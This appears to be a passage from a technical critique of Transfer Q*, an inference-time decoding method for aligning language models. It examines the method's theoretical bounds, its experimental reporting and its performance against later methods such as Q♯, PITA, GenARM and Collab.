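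The improvement resembles that from retraining the baseline model with a smaller β. Multiplying the probability of each whole response by exp(r/α) would give the RLHF solution with 1/β + 1/α in place of 1/β, or β = 0.2 in the example. That model has a reward of 0.838 at a divergence of 1.13, almost the same as Transfer Q*. The match is not exact because Transfer Q* tilts by the average reward of the completions, whereas an exact match would require tilting by α·log E_BL[exp(r/α)]. These two quantities are close when the baseline model's completions have similar rewards.

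Whether moving further from the reference model is desirable depends on how much one trusts the reward model. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, argue for optimizing reward more strongly. They point out that even the exact RLHF solution gives the worse of two responses a higher probability if the reference model makes it more than exp(Δr/β) times as probable as the better one, where Δr is the difference in reward. That factor is about 55 when β = 0.25 and Δr = 1.

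*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, by Huang, Zhan and colleagues, describes how quality declines when a language model overfits to a reward model's errors. Theorem 1 cannot establish whether Transfer Q* avoids this problem, because it treats the reward model's score as the quantity to maximise.

### Estimating the penalised value directly

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) built their method, *Q♯*, around Q_β. They train a model to predict the whole distribution of rewards that the reference model's completions would receive. From this distribution they can compute Q_β for any β, without an aligned baseline model.

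They also prove that controlled decoding can fail on the penalised problem. In their example, which resembles the one by Rashid and colleagues, a left branch always gives a reward of 0.1, while a right branch gives 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. As the penalty shrinks, controlled decoding always goes left, whereas tilting by Q_β leads to the reward of 1. Transfer Q* would rank the right branch higher if its baseline model were the RLHF solution with β below about 1.34, so it avoids the failure only when that model is sufficiently aligned.

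Zhou and colleagues add that controlled decoding ends up further from the reference model if the left branch is much rarer than the right. Their formula omits the divergence added by choosing the rare good ending, log 20 ≈ 3. When that is included, the left branch must be more than 20 times as rare as the right for their claim to hold. The difference can be large in practice. On grade-school arithmetic with Llama 3 8B, they measured a divergence of 2.65 for Q♯ and 6.39 for controlled decoding, at similar accuracy.

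Unlike Theorem 1, their main guarantee covers learning from samples. It assumes that the model class contains the true reward distribution and shows that the average shortfall in the penalised objective shrinks as training continues. However, the bound can be large, because it is proportional to the number of possible tokens and includes a factor that grows exponentially with 1/β. With the β of 0.1 from their experiments and rewards of 0 or 1, that factor can reach e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

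Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) estimate the same value from preferences alone in *PITA*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward between a response and a fixed comparison response equals log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability that people prefer the response to the comparison. Substituting this difference for the reward in Q_β leaves an offset that is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels. They also prove a bound on the shortfall, assuming the reward is a linear function of known features.

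The practical version of PITA simplifies this by training a network to predict the average p over completions and then applying the formula to that average. Suppose one token's completions have p = 0.9 half the time and p = 0.1 the other half, while another token's completions always have p = 0.5. With β = 1, the exact rule favours the first token by about 4.6 to 1, but the practical version treats them as equal. It loses the information about the spread of outcomes that Q_β is used to capture.

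### Where the theorem and the algorithm part ways

The theorem is about a decoder that samples from the tilted distribution, as the one in the preprint by Chakraborty and colleagues does. The theorem also appears in the proceedings version, but it is false for an algorithm that takes the highest-scoring token.

Suppose the baseline model gives one token a probability of 0.4 and six others 0.1 each, and the response ends right after. The first token has a reward of 0 and the others have a reward of 1. With α = 1, the first token has the highest score, since 0.4 is more than 0.1·e ≈ 0.27. The published algorithm therefore picks it and gets a reward of 0, whereas the average reward is 0.6 for the baseline model and 0.80 for the preprint's algorithm. If the baseline model is the RLHF solution with β = 0.25, and ρ* is uniform over the six responses with reward 1, the theorem bounds the shortfall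 in reward at about 0.81, but the published algorithm's shortfall is 1.

The divergence bound can also fail. If every response had a reward of 0, the bound would be zero, but a decoder that always takes the most probable token would still diverge from the reference model's distribution.

Extra assumptions can justify choosing one best token at a time. *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment* (Shin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is close to optimal if the difference in value between two texts of equal length never grows when the same token is added to both. Ordinary language can easily violate this assumption. For example, "The drug is" and "The drug isn't" may be equally good openings, but adding "safe" to both makes one better than the other.

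The theorem also assumes exact averages over the baseline model's completions. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge this in their appendix and call the extension to finite samples standard, but it would take a lot of computation. A 128-token response with ten candidates per step requires 1,280 estimates of TQ*. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, shows that about 540 rollouts per candidate would keep all the estimates within 0.1 of their true values with 95% confidence. Algorithm 1 uses only one rollout per candidate. The proof also assumes that the decoder can choose from the whole vocabulary, while the algorithm misses any good token outside its k candidates.

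The proof assumes that the baseline model exactly maximises the penalised objective for the target reward. A DPO model may not meet this condition, because DPO never uses the reward model that later scores the rollouts. If the reward implied by an otherwise exact DPO model is within δ of the target reward on every response, the reward bound rises by at most 2δ. The divergence bound is harder to adapt because its proof uses the exact formula for the baseline model's probabilities.

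Both bounds would also hold for indirect transfer if the decoder started from π_r and had exact importance weights, because the method would then be the same as direct transfer from ρ_r. Algorithm 1 instead starts from π_BL and weights a single rollout.

### "Double robustness" and the choice of α

Chakraborty and colleagues call Transfer Q* doubly robust because the reward bound is small if β is small or the reference model is close to ρ*. In statistics, a doubly robust estimator relies on two models and remains valid if one of them is wrong. Here the term means only that the product β·KL(ρ*‖ρ_sft) is small when one factor is small enough. A reference model close to ρ* would hardly need aligning, because it would already write the best response almost every time. Whoever trained the baseline model has already chosen β.

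Transfer Q* also suggests tuning α to minimise α·h_α. This is probably a slip, because the bound subtracts that term, so it is tightest when the term is largest. In the A/B example, α·h_α approaches zero both when α is very large and when it is very small. Minimising it therefore doesn't distinguish between a very large α, which leaves the baseline model unchanged with an expected reward of 0.765, and a very small one, which brings the expected reward close to 1.

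Choosing α to maximise α·h_α is not a good rule either. In the example, this term peaks at about 0.067 when α is near 0.2. The expected reward there is about 0.97, and it continues to rise as α falls further.

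## Experiments and later methods

Chakraborty and colleagues tested direct transfer in six set-ups, with language models from 2023 and early 2024.

| Set-up | Prompts | Reference model | Baseline model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UltraFeedback | Mistral-7B | Zephyr-7B | Mistral-7B |
| 2 | HH-RLHF | Pythia-6.9B | Pythia-6.9B with DPO | Pythia-6.9B |
| 3 | Nectar | OpenChat 3.5-7B | Starling-7B | Mistral-7B |
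| 4 | UltraFeedback | Llama-2-7B | Tulu-v2-7B | Mistral-7B |
| 5 | UltraFeedback | Mistral-7B | Zephyr-7B | Gemma-7B |
| 6 | UltraFeedback | Mistral-7B | Zephyr-7B | Gemma-2B |

UltraFeedback and Nectar are public collections of prompts with rated responses. Set-ups 1, 5 and 6 differ only in the reward model, so the six set-ups cover four pairs of reference and baseline models.

The experiments compared Transfer Q* with the baseline model alone, with ARGS applied to the reference model and to the baseline model, and with CD−−, an approximation of controlled decoding. Transfer Q* had the highest average reward in all six set-ups. The paper's main claim is that its average reward was up to 1.45 times that of controlled decoding.

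CD−− is a weak stand-in for controlled decoding. Chakraborty and colleagues had no access to the original code, so they left out the trained prefix scorer, the central part of the method, and they don't explain what replaces it. If CD−− starts from the reference model, as controlled decoding does, some of Transfer Q*'s lead could come from better candidate tokens rather than better Q-values, because Transfer Q* chooses among tokens that an aligned model proposes.

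### How the paper reports rewards

The charts show rescaled rewards. For a method with average reward r, the rescaled value is

(r − r_ref) / (r_TQ* − r_ref),

where r_ref and r_TQ* are the average rewards of the reference model and Transfer Q*. The reference model therefore always scores 0 and Transfer Q* always scores 1. An improvement of 0.01 over the reference model would look the same as an improvement of 10.

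It is unclear whether the 1.45 figure refers to raw or rescaled rewards. If the rewards are rescaled, CD−− achieved about 69% of Transfer Q*'s improvement over the reference model in the set-up where CD−− did worst. If they are raw, the ratio means little, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. For example, if the two averages were 1.45 and 1, adding 10 to every score would reduce the ratio to 1.04 without changing any rankings.

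The same reward model is used to guide decoding and to score the responses. This is less of a problem when comparing Transfer Q* with ARGS, which uses the same reward model, but it puts the unassisted baseline model at a disadvantage. A decoder could also score highly by exploiting the reward model's errors.

Best-of-n, which the paper's first figure shows as an "oracle", did better than Transfer Q* on the paper's own measure, though Transfer Q* narrows the gap. The paper doesn't compare the two at equal compute, although a single 128-token response from Transfer Q* with full rollouts takes as many tokens as best-of-640.

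### GPT-4's ratings and other measures

Ratings from a separate judge avoid some of these problems. Chakraborty and colleagues sampled 300 test prompts and asked GPT-4 to score pairs of responses from 1 to 10 for relevance, accuracy and insight. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that Transfer Q* won or tied.

| Opponent | Set-up 1 | Set-up 2 | Set-up 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS on the reference model | 86.67 | 72.00 | 75.34 |
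| Baseline model alone | 70.67 | 77.34 | 70.00 |
| ARGS on the baseline model | 68.00 | 71.33 | 74.00 |
| CD−− | 66.67 | 65.34 | 67.34 |

The second and third rows are the most informative because both sides of each comparison use the same aligned model. These results suggest that the rollouts improve on that model, which the theory alone could not establish for the published algorithm.

A win-or-tie rate counts ties in favor of both systems, though. If two equally good systems tie a third of the time, each wins a third of the comparisons and has a win-or-tie rate of 67%. Transfer Q* had about the same rate against CD−−, and the paper doesn't report how many comparisons were ties. There is some indirect evidence that ties made up less than a third. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) also used GPT-4 to score HH-RLHF responses from 1 to 10, and reported ties in only 5 to 8% of comparisons.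 If 6% of comparisons were ties, a win-or-tie rate of 66% would mean 60% wins and 34% losses, which would be a real advantage.

The sample may also be smaller than the 300 prompts the paper states. Allowing for rounding, all twelve percentages match a whole number of prompts out of 150. With 300 prompts, this would happen by chance about once in 4,000 times. The 95% margin of error on a rate of 67% is about 5 points with 300 prompts and 7.5 points with 150.

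Transfer Q* also had the highest diversity and coherence on Nectar prompts. Diversity measures how little a response repeats its own phrases, not how much responses differ from one another. Coherence is the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and the response, so a response scores well if it stays on topic, but would also score well if it copied the question. For set-up 1, the paper charts each method's KL divergence from the reference model and presents the result as favourable, but gives no values in the text.

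The test of different values of k and α measured only diversity and coherence. It therefore can't show whether α controls the tradeoff between reward and divergence in practice, or how much a smaller k, which requires less compute, would reduce reward.

The sample responses are mixed in quality. In the preprint, Chakraborty and colleagues show three answers to a request for JavaScript code that converts 31 to binary. ARGS lists unrelated conversions, CD−− begins a loop that breaks off, and Transfer Q* gives a short, correct program. The proceedings version includes a prompt asking for the next number after 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62. The answer is 126, because each number is twice the previous one plus 2. Transfer Q* describes a sequence in which each term is three times the last, and the other two methods also miss the pattern. Most of the printed answers are about a hundred words or shorter, which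 fits a 128-token response limit better than the stated 2,048.

### Tests of indirect transfer

For indirect transfer, Chakraborty and colleagues ran four synthetic tests, two on UltraFeedback and two on Nectar. They created each target reward by altering an existing reward model, for example by setting many of the weights in its final layer to zero. No available model was aligned to the altered rewards, so the decoder had to use a baseline model aligned to a different reward.

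Transfer Q* again had the highest average reward. Its advantage over direct transfer, which ignores the difference between the two rewards, is the paper's main experimental evidence that the importance weights help. This is surprising, given how noisy the weights should be with one rollout per candidate, and hard to interpret without a description of how the experiments computed them. The tests also relied on a damaged reward model, which doesn't represent anyone's preferences, so they show only that the method can raise an unfamiliar score.

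Two further tests used real reward models as targets. One paired Zephyr-7B with a Gemma-7B reward model on UltraFeedback, and the other paired the Pythia baseline model with a Llama-3B reward model on HH-RLHF. Transfer Q* beat the other decoding methods in both. Target and baseline rewards had very different distributions in the second test, which the paper emphasises, but this doesn't establish that the two reward models disagreed, because adding 10 to every reward would shift the distribution without changing how any responses rank. A better measure of disagreement would be how often the two reward models rank a pair of responses differently.

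The paper lists the same prompts, language models and target reward model for the first of these tests as for direct set-up 5. It treats Gemma-7B as the reward Zephyr was aligned to in one experiment and as a different reward in the other. Zephyr's DPO training used neither of the paper's reward models, so whether the set-up counts as direct or indirect transfer is partly a matter of judgement. Running both versions of the algorithm on this set-up would have shown whether the importance weights help with a real reward model, but the paper does not report that comparison.

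### Comparisons in later papers

Few published studies use Transfer Q* as a baseline, and in the two clearest examples it performed poorly. The first is the GenARM paper by Xu and colleagues, which is not fully independent because Furong Huang co-wrote both it and the Transfer Q* paper. Xu and colleagues used 300 HH-RLHF prompts, limited each response to 128 tokens, and timed the methods on a single RTX A6000 graphics card. GPT-4 compared each method's responses with those of a DPO model.

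| Method | Wins against DPO | Ties | Losses | Seconds per 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24% | 5% | 71% | 7.7 |
| Transfer Q* | 31% | 5% | 64% | 130.5 |
| CARDS | 38% | 8% | 54% | 87.1 |
| GenARM | 48% | 7% | 45% | 7.3 |

Transfer Q* won or tied 36% of the time in Xu and colleagues' test, compared with 77% against a DPO model on the same dataset in the original paper. The two tests used different language models and may have implemented the method differently. Xu and colleagues report that ARGS and GenARM steered a supervised fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, but they don't say which model generated the rollouts for Transfer Q*. If they used the same LLaMA model, the test lacked the aligned baseline model that defines Transfer Q*. If they used the DPO model, decoding with Transfer Q* made an aligned model worse.

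The Transfer Q* implementation reportedly saves time by sampling only 20 new tokens per candidate instead of finishing the response. The Transfer Q* paper describes complete rollouts and doesn't mention this shortcut. As a result, the reward model scores unfinished text at most steps, which is the weakness of ARGS that Transfer Q* was meant to remove. If the 2024 experiments used the same code, they tested a 20-token lookahead rather than the published algorithm.

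Even the version with shortened rollouts generates about 25,600 rollout tokens for a 128-token response, which is equivalent to generating 200 complete responses. It took 17 times as long as ARGS. Full rollouts would average 64 tokens, so if time grows in proportion to rollout length, one response would take about seven minutes.

Hu and colleagues, none of whom co-wrote the Transfer Q* paper, compared methods on 100 prompts each from HEx-PHI, which contains harmful requests, and AlpacaEval, which contains everyday instructions. They scored the responses with a reward model that was not used in decoding.

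| Language model and test set | No steering | ARGS | Transfer Q* | Hu and colleagues' value model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, HEx-PHI | −6.47 | −3.51 | −4.52 | 16.25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AlpacaEval | 1.81 | −9.57 | −2.94 | 5.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, HEx-PHI | −21.17 | −17.34 | −18.38 | −3.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AlpacaEval | −17.96 | −18.05 | −18.72 | −8.52 |

Transfer Q* did better than the unsteered model on harmful requests but worse on ordinary instructions. It beat ARGS in only one of the four rows. Hu and colleagues don't name an aligned baseline model for Transfer Q*, so it may have used the unaligned one. They also gave Transfer Q* and ARGS reward models of about the same size as the small language models, but used an 8B reward model to train their own method. The high scores in the last column therefore partly reflect a better reward model. They report no run time for Transfer Q*.

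Neither study fairly tests the method as Chakraborty and colleagues describe it, which uses an aligned baseline model and complete rollouts. The claim that this version outperforms its rivals still depends on the original experiments.

Like Transfer Q*, the reward-guided method EBD decodes slowly. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that, on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, EBD took 8 to 22 times as long as ordinary decoding on objective tasks and 20 to 35 times as long on subjective ones. With Llama-3-8B, an objective question took 80 seconds instead of 6. Those runs did not use software for fast batched generation, so an optimised system should be quicker. ARGS, another reward-guided method, adds much less time. With OPT-2.7b, Khanov and colleagues found that it took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding.

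### Rewards for single tokens

GenARM is fast because it needs no rollouts. Xu and colleagues train a second language model, π_r, whose log-probabilities serve as rewards for single tokens. The reward for a whole response is their sum:

r(x,y) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t | x, y_<t).

GenARM trains its reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of complete responses, as for an ordinary reward model. This took about 4% longer than training an ordinary reward model of the same size. During decoding, GenARM samples each token z with probability proportional to π_sft(z|s)·π_r(z|s)^(1/β), which requires one pass through each model.

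Xu and colleagues prove that this form loses no generality. Subtracting log Σ exp(r) over all responses turns any reward into a log-probability, and every preference stays the same because the subtracted amount depends only on the prompt. The proof applies to whole responses, but GenARM normalises the probabilities at every token, which can give a different result. If all three responses in the earlier example with tokens A and B have equal rewards, the RLHF solution leaves the reference model unchanged, so A keeps its probability of 0.5. The matching π_r gives each response a probability of one third, and A begins two of them. With β = 1, GenARM would pick A with probability 0.67, only because A has more possible endings.

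The method roughly matched DPO on HH-RLHF. On AlpacaEval 2, using a 7B reward model to steer a 70B language model closed more than 70% of the gap between the larger model's supervised and DPO versions. The method also beat best-of-16 in head-to-head comparisons, although best-of-16 did better against GPT-4 on the length-corrected measure. In these tests, ARGS needed a reward weight of 0.4 instead of 1.5 to avoid producing gibberish.

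GenARM is less flexible than Transfer Q* because it needs a new π_r for each set of preferences, while Transfer Q* can use any existing reward model. Developers can combine several π_r models with adjustable weights, for instance to balance helpfulness against harmlessness. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) extend this approach by handling several objectives with a single reward model.

Other methods score longer pieces of text less often. CARDS, the third method in the GenARM comparison, generates text in short segments and selects them with an ordinary reward model. It was faster than Transfer Q* and beat DPO more often than Transfer Q* did, but it took 12 times as long as GenARM. STARS, a 2025 method, also scores segments.

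### Value models and selective steering

Chakraborty and colleagues propose reducing the computation by training a value model, as in controlled decoding. However, *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that controlled decoding with a trained value function did not meaningfully improve Llama3-8B-Instruct, even when tested with different reward models, amounts of data and network designs, including one design that had worked in other set-ups.

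Hu and colleagues change the training loss. The CD-FUDGE loss pushes the prediction at every token toward the final reward, whereas theirs pushes only the average prediction over a response toward it. This lets predictions vary within a response, but it only loosely constrains each one. For a two-token response with a reward of 1, predictions of 1 and 1 fit perfectly, and so do predictions of 0 and 2.

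To check that the variation was meaningful, the researchers inserted the phrase "Banana elephant purple." into responses. When the phrase appeared at least a quarter of the way through, the new value model scored its tokens about 3 to 5 standard deviations below the rest, compared with 1 to 2 for a model trained with the older loss. The model trained with the older loss was better at detecting nonsense at the very start. The experiment shows that the new model detects damaged text, which is different from predicting the reward a response will receive once it is finished, as a Q-value does.

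Sparse junction steering uses its value model only when the entropy of the language model's next-token probabilities is high. Results were usually best when it steered 20 to 80% of tokens, and worse when it steered more. Steering about 20% of tokens matched best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation. Combined with best-of-n, the method reached the same quality as best-of-n alone 5 to 19 times faster, but used about twice the memory.

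The gains depended heavily on the language model. With selective steering, the unaligned Qwen3-1.7B scored higher than its officially aligned version on both harmful requests and everyday instructions. Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.4 on everyday instructions, compared with 11.1 for its aligned version. Hu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the base model's poor fluency.

Transfer Q* could use the same idea and skip the rollouts when one token is so much more probable than the rest that the reward term cannot change the choice. If only a fifth of the steps needed rollouts, spread evenly over the response, computation would fall by about 80%. Neither paper tests this combination.

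### Switching between aligned models

*Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) extends Transfer Q* to several aligned models. For each candidate token and each model, it estimates the expected target reward if that model writes the rest of the response, then subtracts α times the KL divergence between that model's next-token probabilities and the reference model's. It appends the token with the highest result, so different models can contribute different parts of a response.

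Using several models could help when no single one suits the target reward, because one may be good at chemistry and another at clear explanation. But the penalty is the same for every token a given model considers, so the rule, unlike Transfer Q*, ignores how probable each candidate is and chooses among that model's candidates by value estimates alone. If those estimates come from rollouts, each additional model requires another full set of rollouts.

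The paper reports up to 1.56 times the average reward of the leading earlier decoding method and a GPT-4 win-or-tie rate of up to 71.89%. As in the Transfer Q* paper, the reward ratio depends on the reward scale, and the win-or-tie rate includes an unknown share of ties.
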